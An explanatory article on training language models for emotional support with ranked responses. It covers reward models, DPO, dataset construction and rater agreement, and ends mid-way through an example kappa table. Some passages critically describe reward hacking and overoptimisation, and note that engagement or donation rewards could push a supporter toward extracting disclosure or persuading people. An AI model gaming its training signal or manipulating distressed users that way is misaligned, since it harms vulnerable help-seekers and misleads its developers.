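# Training language models on ranked responses for emotional support conversation

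## What does it mean to train a language model on ranked responses?

In an emotional support conversation, a help-seeker describes a problem or some distress, and a supporter tries to ease the distress and help the person cope. The supporter may be a friend, a helpline volunteer or a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). One way to make a language model a better supporter is to train it on ranked responses. A rater orders several answers to the same message from better to worse, and the developer then adjusts the model to write more like the higher-ranked answers and less like the lower-ranked ones.

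The general technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The word "human" can mislead, because in most of the popular datasets for the simpler forms of this training, another language model rates the responses (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

An invented example will serve for all the steps. A help-seeker writes: "My dad died in March. Today my manager said I seem checked out, and I sat in the car park and cried for half an hour. Everyone else has moved on." Here are four candidate responses, that is, four possible answers to this one message, produced so that a rater can compare them:

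- A: "I'm so sorry about your dad. Hearing that from your manager, when you're working hard just to get through the day, sounds painful. What was on your mind in the car?"
- B: "I'm sorry for your loss. Grief often affects concentration for months. You could ask about bereavement leave or a lighter workload for a while."
- C: "Your manager sounds heartless! You deserve so much better. Stay strong, it will all work out!"
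- D: "March was a while ago. Keep busy, and try to leave your private life at home."

Suppose the rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Few people would put D first, but the order of A and B is much more open to dispute.

### Before any ranking

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. It can then write fluent prose on many subjects, including grief, but it does not reliably answer what people write to it. In Lambert's example, a pre-trained model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Given the message about the father, such a model might continue in the help-seeker's voice for another two paragraphs.

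Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by continuing the same next-token training on messages paired with good responses, counting only the model's errors on the response. If response A is one of the examples, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce "I'm" after the message, then "so" after "I'm", and so on to the end. After enough examples, the model answers a message instead of continuing it.

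A collection of good replies contains no bad ones, so nothing in it marks "keep busy" as a mistake. Ranked responses mark D as worse than A, and the training signal applies to the whole response instead of to one token at a time. Writing a good reply to a grieving stranger also takes skill and time, but many people who could not have written A can see that it is better than D. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert thinks the same is true when the rater is a model.

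The best-known early evidence that ranking adds something comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example responses, which they used to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting models, and the researchers trained the fine-tuned model further on those rankings. When the contractors compared outputs, they preferred the model trained on rankings to the one fine-tuned only on the example responses, and preferred both to plain GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The tasks were general ones such as drafting, brainstorming and answering questions, so the result supports the method but provides little evidence about how well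 it works for emotional support.

### From one ranking to six pairs

For most training methods, developers break each ranking into preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same message, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The ranking A, B, C, D yields six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of n responses yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

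Six pairs is a lot to get from one sitting, but they are far from independent evidence. If the rater misread the message, all six may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made their scoring model overfit, meaning it fitted the training pairs closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one message together.

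Breaking the ranking into pairs also loses information about how much better one response is than another. A is slightly better than B and much better than D, but both judgments are recorded the same way. Meta tried to preserve this difference for its Llama 2 models by adding a margin to the training formula, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the benefit had shrunk. A "chosen" response can also be bad. In the pair C over D, C is chosen only because D is worse, even though C insults a manager the supporter has never met and promises something nobody can promise.

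Many public datasets contained only pairs from the start. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) notes that the methods can handle several ranked responses per message, but that almost all openly available datasets consist of pairs.

### Turning pairs into a score

A reward model is trained on preference data to give any response a single numerical score. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its final layer, so that it reads a message and a response and outputs a score instead of predicting the next token. The training data contain no target scores, only which of two responses was preferred, so developers need a rule that relates scores to preferences.

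The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would imply the same chance, because only the difference matters. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning alone and doesn't show that A is a good response.

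Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its implied probabilities fit the rater's choices. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For A over B, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were equal, the implied chance of the rater's choice would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Lowering the average loss over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones, with the strongest push on pairs the model has in the wrong order.

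### Using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a message, the reward model scores each one, and the system sends the response with the highest score. If the four candidates score 1.2, 0.2, −0.5 and −2.0, the help-seeker receives A. This requires n times as much text generation for every reply, and the system can only choose among the responses the model produced. If all four are variations on C, the help-seeker receives a response like C. In a related method, rejection sampling, the developer makes the improvement permanent by collecting the highest-scoring responses to many messages and running supervised fine-tuning on them.

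Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, again and again over a large set of messages. The danger is that the reward model has learned from a limited range of text. Outside that range it may give high scores to responses that no rater would like, and a model trained hard enough will drift toward them, which is one form of what researchers call overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model. With the penalty, training maximises the average of

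r(y) − β × ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

where p(y) is the probability that the model now gives to response y, p₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence KL.) If A scores 1.2 and has become about seven times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 2, and with β at 0.1 the score after the penalty is 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety. Without it the model may collapse onto one high-scoring answer, and every bereaved person would get the same three sentences.

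The value of β has a large effect on the optimal model. Rafailov and colleagues use the known result that the best possible model for this objective gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A's one-point lead over B, which reflected a rater who would prefer A only 73% of the time, thus multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, a model that fully reached this optimum would almost never write B unless it had started with an overwhelming preference for it.

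### Training without a reward model

The same result works in reverse. If the reward determines the best model, then the best model reveals the reward. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of p(y)/p₀(y), plus a term that depends only on the message. Both responses in a pair answer the same message, so that awkward term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains fits straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Writing L(y) for the log-ratio ln[p(y)/p₀(y)], the loss for one pair is:

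loss = −ln σ(β × [L(chosen) − L(rejected)])

In the pair that ranks A over D, with β at 0.1, A might have a log-ratio of +2 partway through training, which means the model is about seven times as likely to write it as at the start. D might have a log-ratio of −3, which means its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of its starting value. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so σ(0.5) is 0.622 and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, the model was identical to its reference, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

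DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or generate new responses during training, so it takes little compute and is fairly easy to run. It also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 for A and −6 for D give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, although the model is now only about a third as likely to write A as it was before training. Lambert describes a common pattern in which both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data. It is not well known how much harm this does in practice, but it seems worth worrying about in emotional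 support, because no rater has looked at those responses.

### Offline and online pairs

A model learns little from the pair A over D if it would never have written D. Whether that happens depends on where the pairs come from. Offline pairs are collected beforehand by the developer, often from other models. Online pairs come from the model being trained. It writes several responses, a rater or reward model ranks them, and the next round of training uses the rankings. If the model tends to cheerlead, as C does, online pairs will include examples of its own cheerleading, while offline pairs may not. The drawback of online pairs is that responses must be ranked throughout training, which in practice favours using a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) instead of a human.

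Lambert reads the general evidence as showing that online methods perform somewhat better than plain DPO, and that the choice of algorithm matters less than the starting model and the data. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, compared offline and online training on a task very close to emotional support, responding to the kind of messages that clients bring to counselling. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 each way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the offline pairs. For the online pairs, the model in training wrote eight responses to each message, a reward model trained on those GPT-4o labels scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair.

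GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies with its own. It preferred the offline-trained model's replies 72.9% of the time and the online-trained model's 87.0% of the time. When the researchers told the models to keep to about the length of GPT-4o's replies, the figures fell to 49.3% and 77.0%. Length therefore explains a good part of both scores, but not the advantage of online training, which grew. Because GPT-4o both produced the labels and judged the replies, the experiment is good evidence that training on online pairs brings a model closer to GPT-4o's preferences, but it doesn't show whether a help-seeker would notice the difference.

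### Why support is hard to label

Training this way assumes that the ranking is correct. That is reasonable in fields such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answers and label the pair accordingly. Emotional support has no single correct answer to check against. Lambert contrasts asking which of two poems is better with asking who is president of the United States, and choosing between A and B is like choosing between the poems. People disagree even over simpler material. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when they compared samples four at a time, judging sentiment in one task and summaries in another.

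The right response also depends on the person and the moment. If the help-seeker is meeting the manager at nine tomorrow morning, B is more useful, and A's gentle question may grate. A rater who sees only three sentences of text cannot know about the meeting. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the people who wrote them wanted. Collecting more labels does not solve this problem. If half the raters prefer A and half prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when both have equal scores, and those scores don't show that some people want to talk while others want a plan.

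A rater also judges a response on reading it, before seeing how it affects the help-seeker. C might feel wonderful that evening but leave the help-seeker angrier at the manager and just as alone a week later. The help-seeker might find B a little cold, yet take a month of leave because of it, which helps more than the reply itself. The pair would be labeled B over C whether or not any of this happened, because the rater had already chosen.

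## How is a dataset of ranked support responses built?

Most teams build the dataset in roughly the same way. They collect messages from help-seekers, obtain several candidate responses to each message, and score or rank the candidates. They then turn the results into pairs of preferred and rejected responses, discard the pairs they trust least, and have a few people check the remaining labels. Rejected responses are often the hardest part to find because a collection of good conversations contains few bad replies.

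### Two collections of human conversations

Much of the later work starts from one of two collections. One is EmpatheticDialogues, released in 2019, which holds about 25,000 short dialogues between two people, each written around one of 32 emotion labels. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, call it the benchmark dataset for empathetic conversation, although they also cite criticism of how its creators annotated it. In their tests, its replies averaged 65 characters, well under half the length of response A.

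ESConv, from 2021, is closer to emotional support proper. It contains 1,295 conversations, with an average of about 23 utterances each (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*). The supporter explores the problem, comforts the person, and then helps them towards some action. Each supporter turn is labelled with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or offering a suggestion. ESConv's creators also released FailedESConv, a set of 196 conversations in which the support failed (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *DecoupledESC*).

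Neither collection includes rankings. Each message has only one human reply, so anyone who wants pairs must either find another reply to compare with it or start over with new candidates.

### PsyCoPref: from messages to pairs

Zhang and colleagues built PsyCoPref, the dataset on which they compared offline and online training, from messages in several public counselling datasets. They removed duplicates and messages shorter than 100 characters or longer than 1,000, which left 26,483 messages averaging 366 characters. The message about the father, at about 145 characters, would be just long enough to include. The largest group, 9,054 messages, concerns core mental health problems such as anxiety and depression. Grief and loss account for 1,023. Only 529, or 2%, fall under crisis and safety, which covers self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. Another 860 fall under counselling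 fundamentals, professional ethics or legal matters, so some messages probably don't come from people in distress.

Language models wrote all the candidate responses. For each message, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 20 and told each one that it was a professional psychotherapist in a session with a client. The pool ranged from small open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to commercial ones, including GPT-4o.

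GPT-4o then scored the responses on seven principles that the researchers had drawn up with experts in social work and psychiatry: empathy, relevance to the person, clarity and brevity, absence of harmful content, encouragement of self-exploration, support for the person's autonomy and confidence, and sensitivity to how ready the person is to change. The prompt presented the four responses as the work of "different psychotherapists" and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on a given principle, with a reason. The template puts each score before its reason. A language model writes in order, so if GPT-4o followed the template, the reason could not have affected the score. The researchers averaged each response's seven scores to get its overall score, giving every principle equal weight.

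Suppose GPT-4o's seven scores add up to 32 for response A, 27 for B, 20 for C and 12 for D, giving averages of 4.57, 3.86, 2.86 and 1.71. For training, the researchers kept every pair whose averages differed by at least 1. Here they would keep five of the six possible pairs and discard A over B, which has a gap of 0.71. For testing, they paired only the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and kept that pair only if its gap was also at least 1. In this example, the test pair would be A over D, which should be easy to rank correctly.

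The real data produced far fewer pairs per message than this example. The researchers obtained 34,329 pairs from 23,192 training messages, about 1.5 per message, although four candidates could have produced six. In roughly three quarters of the possible pairs, the scores differed by less than one point. The 3,291 messages held out for testing produced 2,324 pairs. The other 967 messages (29%) produced none because GPT-4o scored even the best and worst of the four responses less than a point apart.

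### The therapists' check

Zhang and colleagues hired two professional psychotherapists through the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked them to choose the better response in 200 pairs drawn at random from the dataset. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One matched GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

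If the therapists always picked one response or the other, the first disagreed with 16 labels and the second with 30, which makes 46 disagreements. The therapists differed from each other on 26 pairs, and each of those pairs accounts for one disagreement with a label. The remaining 20 disagreements come from pairs on which both therapists preferred the response that GPT-4o had rated lower. Each of those pairs accounts for two disagreements, so there were 10 of them. In the opinion of these two experts, about 5% of the labels are wrong and another 13% are open to dispute.

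That is a good result for such inexpensive labels. But the 200 pairs came from the finished dataset, after the researchers had removed every pair with a gap below one point. The therapists never judged close cases such as A against B, where agreement would presumably be lower. Their check supports the claim that GPT-4o can tell a clearly better response from a clearly worse one, but it gives much less support to the finer claim that the dataset captures what professional therapists prefer.

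### What models learned from PsyCoPref

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on these pairs scored the chosen response higher in about 98% of test pairs. Three leading general-purpose reward models did so in between 58% and 87% of pairs. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers only prompted to pick the better response, reached 88%.

The reward model's 98% accuracy is surprisingly high for a task on which two therapists agree 87% of the time. This is partly because the test pairs are easy, since each compares the best of four responses with the worst. It is also because the labels come from GPT-4o, whose judgments are probably more predictable than those of therapists as a group. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, as the therapists' sample suggests, a reward model that matches 98% of the labels must reproduce at least three in five of those errors.

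The reward model may also have learned to recognise which model wrote a response. Some of the 20 models in the pool had their responses chosen far more often than others, and those from institutions in non-English-speaking countries tended to do worse. A reward model could therefore score well by identifying the writer, without judging the support offered. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how much this happened.

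Much of the difference between good and bad responses in PsyCoPref also seems to be general quality. In a comparison of reward models trained on 10,000 examples each, one trained only on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset with no focus on counselling, still ranked 85.5% of the PsyCoPref test pairs correctly. One trained only on PsyCoPref ranked 96.3% correctly, but it scored 74.5% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 88.8% for the HelpSteer2 model. A model trained on an equal mix of the two datasets scored 95.8% on PsyCoPref and 89.6% on RewardBench, so including general data lowered PsyCoPref accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

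The language models also improved a great deal, at least according to GPT-4o. After online training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate rose from 29.3% to 87.0%, or from 18.5% to 77.0% at similar length. GPT-4o's use as both labeller and judge is more worrying because it applied the same seven principles in both roles. It was also one of the 20 models in the pool, so as labeller it graded its own response for about one message in five.

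The two therapists' judgments are the best evidence that the trained model learned something professionals value, and not merely what GPT-4o rates highly. They also compared the model's replies with GPT-4o's, in 100 pairs with the length limit and 100 without, not knowing which order the replies came in. They preferred the trained model overall in both settings and on nearly every principle, and gave the same verdict as GPT-4o in 82.5% of cases. The main exception was clarity without the length limit, because the trained model wrote more. But the therapists were also working from the researchers' principles, and they were reading isolated replies to strangers' messages.

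One of the researchers' examples shows why the choice of principles matters. A client describes growing fears over the winter that relatives want to kill them and that someone has tampered with their food, and suspects that this is "something more" than anxiety. The trained model's reply acknowledges the distress at length, asks about the other symptoms and offers to look for triggers and grounding techniques. The researchers consider it better than GPT-4o's reply because it is more detailed and more collaborative. Neither reply suggests a medical assessment, and none of the seven principles directly rewards suggesting one, since the safety principle concerns harmful language or content in the reply. The researchers say that a therapist should review any such response before a client sees it.

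PsyCoPref also contains only single exchanges, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so every response in it is an opening response. The principles reward a warm acknowledgement followed by a question, which is a sensible way to begin. By the fifth turn, repeating this pattern could be very frustrating, and the dataset has no pairs that would train a model to stop.

The researchers also tracked the win rate against GPT-4o during training. With offline pairs, it rose and then fell for both model sizes, while with online pairs it was steadier. They interpreted the rise and fall as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model gets better at satisfying the training objective in ways that don't improve its responses. That may be right, but a difference between GPT-4o's preferences and people's can't explain the fall, because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences used in training and judged the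 responses. Overfitting could produce the same curve, although each model went through the pairs only once. So could DPO's tendency to move probability towards responses that no one has rated.

### A reply to the wrong feeling

PsyCoPref needed a judge to decide which response was worse, but Sotolar and colleagues did not use one. They took the last human reply in each EmpatheticDialogues conversation as the chosen response. For the rejected response, they drew a random human reply from a conversation labeled with the opposite emotion on Plutchik's wheel, a diagram by the psychologist Robert Plutchik in which opposite emotions face each other. Joy is opposite sadness, so the rejected response to the message about the father might be "Congratulations! When do you start?"

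These pairs teach a model to match its reply to the other person's feeling. Both replies come from the same collection of human writing, so the model can't tell them apart by length or a machine-like style, but it can by relevance. "When do you start?" belongs to a different conversation, and a model can learn to avoid it by staying on topic, without learning anything about how to talk to a grieving person. Reply D, which is on topic but unkind, would be a more useful bad example.

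The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, first on the human replies with supervised fine-tuning and then on the pairs with DPO. Their main automatic measure is the difference between a classifier's empathy scores for the model's replies and for the human ones, where smaller is better. The average difference fell from 0.773 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.701 after DPO. All of the improvement came from one of the measure's three components, emotional reactions, while the other two got slightly worse.

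Human raters with a background in psychology or social work then scored replies in 135 conversations. They overwhelmingly preferred the original Zephyr to the trained versions. The training had succeeded in making the model write like the people in EmpatheticDialogues, but the raters scored those people's replies lower than the generated ones. Length accounts for some of these results. The original Zephyr averaged 152 characters per reply and the DPO model 63, and when the researchers made the original write shorter replies, the DPO model did as well or better on most measures.

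A rejected response can also be relevant to what the person said but fit the wrong emotion. *Empathetic Response in Audio-Visual Conversations Using Emotion Preference Optimization and MambaCompressor* (2024) has a language model answer the same sentence several times, each time assuming that the speaker feels a different emotion. A similarity check then selects the reply least like the correct one as the rejected response. The researchers generated these replies with the same model they were about to train, because they found that another model's replies would differ too much to be useful for learning. Since both the correct and rejected replies address what the person said, the model has to use the person's emotion to tell them apart. It may still learn a crude rule, such as answering every sad message in a subdued voice.

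### The model's own mistakes

The rejected response can also come from the model that needs correcting. Zhang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on ESConv and had them reply to messages in the same dataset. A language model then sorted the replies by the kind of error they contained, following examples of each error that three psychologists had labelled. The psychologists didn't label the dataset itself. Where the sorting model found a typical counselling error, the researchers used the faulty reply as the rejected response and the human reply from ESConv as the chosen one.

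They produced 11,887 such pairs. The rejected reply lacked empathy in 4,371 of them, was a template that would fit almost anyone in 3,916, and pushed the person toward a better mood too soon in 3,600. Reply C, "Stay strong, it will all work out!", has at least the last two of these faults. Another 21,370 pairs concern only the choice of strategy.

The researchers kept strategy separate from wording because rejecting a whole turn can penalise a good strategy for bad wording. For example, if asking a question is the right move but the model words it clumsily, rejecting the turn may teach the model to ask fewer questions. In a test with two kinds of pairs, models became more biased towards certain strategies when the rejected turn had the right strategy and bad wording than when both were wrong. The researchers therefore trained one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply.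 DPO then reduced a measure of the Llama model's strategy bias from 0.23 to 0.15, whereas the same measure had risen slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28, with joint training.

This method teaches a model about its own faults, which is the main advantage of online pairs. However, every chosen reply comes from a person and every rejected one from a machine, and the two differ in ways unrelated to counselling. For example, the chosen replies average 125 characters and the rejected ones 84. A model that only learned to write replies about 50% longer would fit many of these pairs.

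The human replies are a questionable ideal here, as they are in EmPO. GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model, rated the final Llama model 2.64 out of 5 for empathy, up from 2.36 before any training, but the Llama model's professionalism score fell from 3.21 to 2.73. Three licensed psychology experts preferred the final model to the jointly trained DPO model on all four qualities they compared. However, the sorting model classified at most 27% of the final model's replies as free of errors, about 7 percentage points more than after supervised fine-tuning.

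Ye and colleagues had the model write both replies, so the two no longer differed in authorship. The model first answers a message, then summarises the help-seeker's personality, situation and emotional state, and uses that summary to rewrite its answer. The revision becomes the chosen response and the first answer becomes the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the model should produce something like the revision on its first attempt. Its reply to the message about the father would ideally mention the manager and the loneliness of "everyone else has moved on" instead of opening with a stock phrase.

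A filter removes poor-quality data, but no one ranks the two versions. The revised reply is labeled as better on the assumption that the model improves its replies when it revises them. If the model tends to add a sentence of praise each time, training on the pairs will teach it to praise people more. There is some evidence from actual conversations that the training helped. Fifty undergraduates each talked with a version of the model for at least eight turns, and the ratings they gave rose over two rounds of training, with notable gains in helpfulness, informativeness and engagement.

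### Looking ahead in the conversation

Two groups have tried to judge a reply by how the conversation continues after it, rather than by its text, as in all the methods above. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go, which explores possible continuations, focusing mostly on the promising ones.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, used it to build a dataset called ESC-Pro. They started with 100 conversations from ExTES, a collection that language models had written. One language model plays the help-seeker, another the supporter, a third proposes strategies for the supporter's next turn and a fourth scores the result. At each step, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

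Q + c × P × √N(parent) / (N + 1)

where Q is the average score of the conversations that have passed through the branch so far, N is the number of visits to it, N(parent) is the number of visits to the point from which it leaves, P is a prior weight for the branch and c sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose that c × P is 0.5 and the parent has had 16 visits. A branch with an average of 0.3 after nine visits gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.5. A branch with an average of only 0.2 after one visit gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 4/2 = 1.2, so the search tries the neglected one.

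The models then continue the conversation for a few turns. The scoring model rates the supporter on empathy, information, human-like manner and choice of strategy, and the search includes that score in the average for every branch that led there. For a message like the one about the father, A might score higher because the help-seeker's answer to its question makes better support possible three turns later. The researchers paired turns from complete conversations that averaged above a threshold with alternatives at the same point that averaged below it.

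The 100 conversations were expanded into 423, with 14,383 utterances, of which 8,157 served as rejected responses. Evaluators then checked 100 pairs. They favoured the chosen response on strategy in 61% of comparisons and the rejected one in 15%. The split on empathy was much closer, at 46% to 33%, with the rest tied. ESC-Pro therefore seems fairly reliable for training a model to choose strategies but poor for training empathy, since in a third of cases it would train the model to prefer the less empathetic reply. The chosen utterances are also about a quarter longer than the rejected ones.

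The other project, *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), scores replies by the outcomes of simulated conversations instead of using a scoring model. The researchers trained a simulator to play a help-seeker, using Chinese counselling conversations written by GPT-4, and gave it problems from 4,000 questions that people had posted on a Chinese mental health platform. With each message, the simulator also writes a description of the help-seeker's current thoughts and feelings. When the conversation ends, a simple text-matching rule gives it a 1 if no negative thoughts or feelings remain unexpressed, and a 0 otherwise. A reply's value is roughly the share of continuations from it that score 1.

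This rewards patience and careful listening over several turns, which no dataset of single exchanges can do. It also rewards getting people to say everything, whether or not saying it helps them. A supporter trained this way is rewarded less for offering B's practical advice than for asking another question that draws out more. The method also depends on a simulated person, who may open up more easily than a real one, or for different reasons. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to persuading people to give to charity, where the reward was the size of the donation. The search finds whatever leads to the specified ending, so the developer must choose an ending that is good for the person.

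### Three viewpoints, one judge

In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (August 2026) tried to broaden how responses are judged. They simulated conversations based on ESConv and had three language models reason about each one in stages, covering the situation, the client's state, and the kind of response that would help. At each stage, they kept a strong line of reasoning and a weak one. GPT-4o then wrote one reply from each. Because the same model wrote both replies, style reveals much less about which one is better than it does in pairs of human and machine replies.

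Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-chat, scored the replies from the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge, using seven measures in all. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen reply was at least as good on all seven and strictly better on at least three, which left 3,667 pairs. This rule is stricter than averaging the scores, which would let a large lead in warmth make up for a failure to address the problem. It would surely keep a pair that ranks A over D, but probably not one that ranks A over B, because B does more about the problem at work.

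The three viewpoints are not fully independent, because GPT-5-chat supplied all of them. It also judged the final results, which repeats the circularity in PsyCoPref. It gave the trained 7-billion-parameter model an average of 8.63 out of 10, against 8.59 for GPT-4o with access to the same example replies. The trained model scored higher on showing empathy without lecturing (9.60 to 8.96) but lower on targeting the client's core problem (7.65 to 7.96). Human annotators read replies in 100 conversations and preferred the trained model to GPT-4o in 57.

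An example from Liu and colleagues illustrates the trade-off. A client whose friends make hurtful jokes asks whether to keep spending time with them. An earlier version of the model suggests thinking about what boundaries to set. The final version instead says that the client's feelings make sense and invites the client to talk more. The researchers present this as an improvement because the response is warmer and avoids premature advice. Some clients would agree, but others would notice that the reply didn't answer their question.

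### How bad should the rejected response be?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that training on the best response against the worst works less well as the number of scored candidates grows. They generated up to 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and treated the scores for each prompt as a bell curve. They picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean.) They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings of these responses and trained four models on each dataset.

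Rejected responses worked best when they scored about two standard deviations below the mean. When these were paired with responses two standard deviations above the mean, one version of Llama 3 won 48.2% of comparisons on a test of general instructions, after an adjustment for length. That was about 3 percentage points more than with the usual pairing of highest and lowest. Pairs with the very lowest response produced the lowest training loss but weaker models, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. A model that would almost never write D probably learns less from D than from C.

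Small gaps between the chosen and rejected responses did far more harm. When the chosen response stayed the same and the rejected one scored one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate dropped to 34.6%, apparently because the model couldn't learn what made one response better than the other.

Generating 200 responses per message is impractical for most developers, so Xiao and colleagues recommend a shortcut: reject the lowest-scoring of five random responses and choose the highest-scoring of as many as the developer can generate. They treat the lowest of five as an approximation of the point two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, it is only about 1.2 standard deviations below on average, and reaching 2 would take nearly 30 responses. With the eight responses per message that Zhang and colleagues used for online training, the lowest would average about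 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. The five-response shortcut still worked in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the exact position matters less than avoiding both extremes.

These experiments used general instructions, and the best position might differ for emotional support. They still give some evidence for PsyCoPref's rule of discarding pairs with a gap below one point. A narrow gap can mean that both responses are equally good for everyone, in which case a model has nothing to learn from the pair. But the rule also discards pairs like A and B, where each response would be much better for a different person.

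## Who ranks the responses, and how far do raters agree?

In the example about the father, whether A ranks above B depends largely on the rater. Developers can use four kinds of rater: crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay; clinicians, such as psychologists and psychiatrists; the users themselves; and LLM judges.

### What each rater can see

A crowdworker sees a few lines of text and some instructions. Crowdworkers are cheap enough to hire by the hundred, but most know no more about counselling than the average person. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues point out in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) that crowdworkers tend not to read complicated guidelines, so longer guidelines alone won't fix poor labels.

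A clinician notices more in the same text. A psychiatrist would probably think of psychosis at once on reading that the PsyCoPref client suspected someone had tampered with their food. But clinicians' time is scarce. *CounselBench*, a test of how well language models answer mental health questions, contains 2,000 evaluations by 100 professionals, whereas GPT-4o produced about 740,000 scores for PsyCoPref. A clinician reading a transcript also misses what a session would reveal, such as the client's tone of voice.

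Users know whether the meeting with the manager is tomorrow, whether they have already asked about leave, and whether the reply made them feel better. Their ratings cost little if a developer collects them from ordinary use, but recruiting people in distress for a study is slow and requires ethical safeguards. Users can also miss dangers that a clinician would catch. For example, someone who believes strangers are inserting thoughts into their head may well prefer a reply that agrees. Users often see only one reply, so they can't tell whether another would have been better.

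Using simulated users avoids the problem of recruiting people but loses most of this private knowledge. For example, Wang and colleagues' simulator can't take a meeting tomorrow into account unless its description mentions one. Their search also allowed only one reaction to each reply, although they acknowledge that people's reactions vary.

An LLM judge works from the text and its prompt, and it can score thousands of responses for a small fraction of what clinicians would charge. Kumar and colleagues list its known faults, which include scores that change between runs, answers that sound sensible but are wrong, and human-like biases. A single LLM judge may also make the same mistake throughout a dataset, and a model trained on the labels can learn it, whereas ten crowdworkers make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

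### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. If both raters call nearly every response acceptable, their raw agreement will be high even if neither has read the responses.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same proportion of labels but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more than chance. Here are two invented batches of 100 responses, each labelled by two raters:

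| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both say acceptable | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first rater says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Both say unacceptable | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
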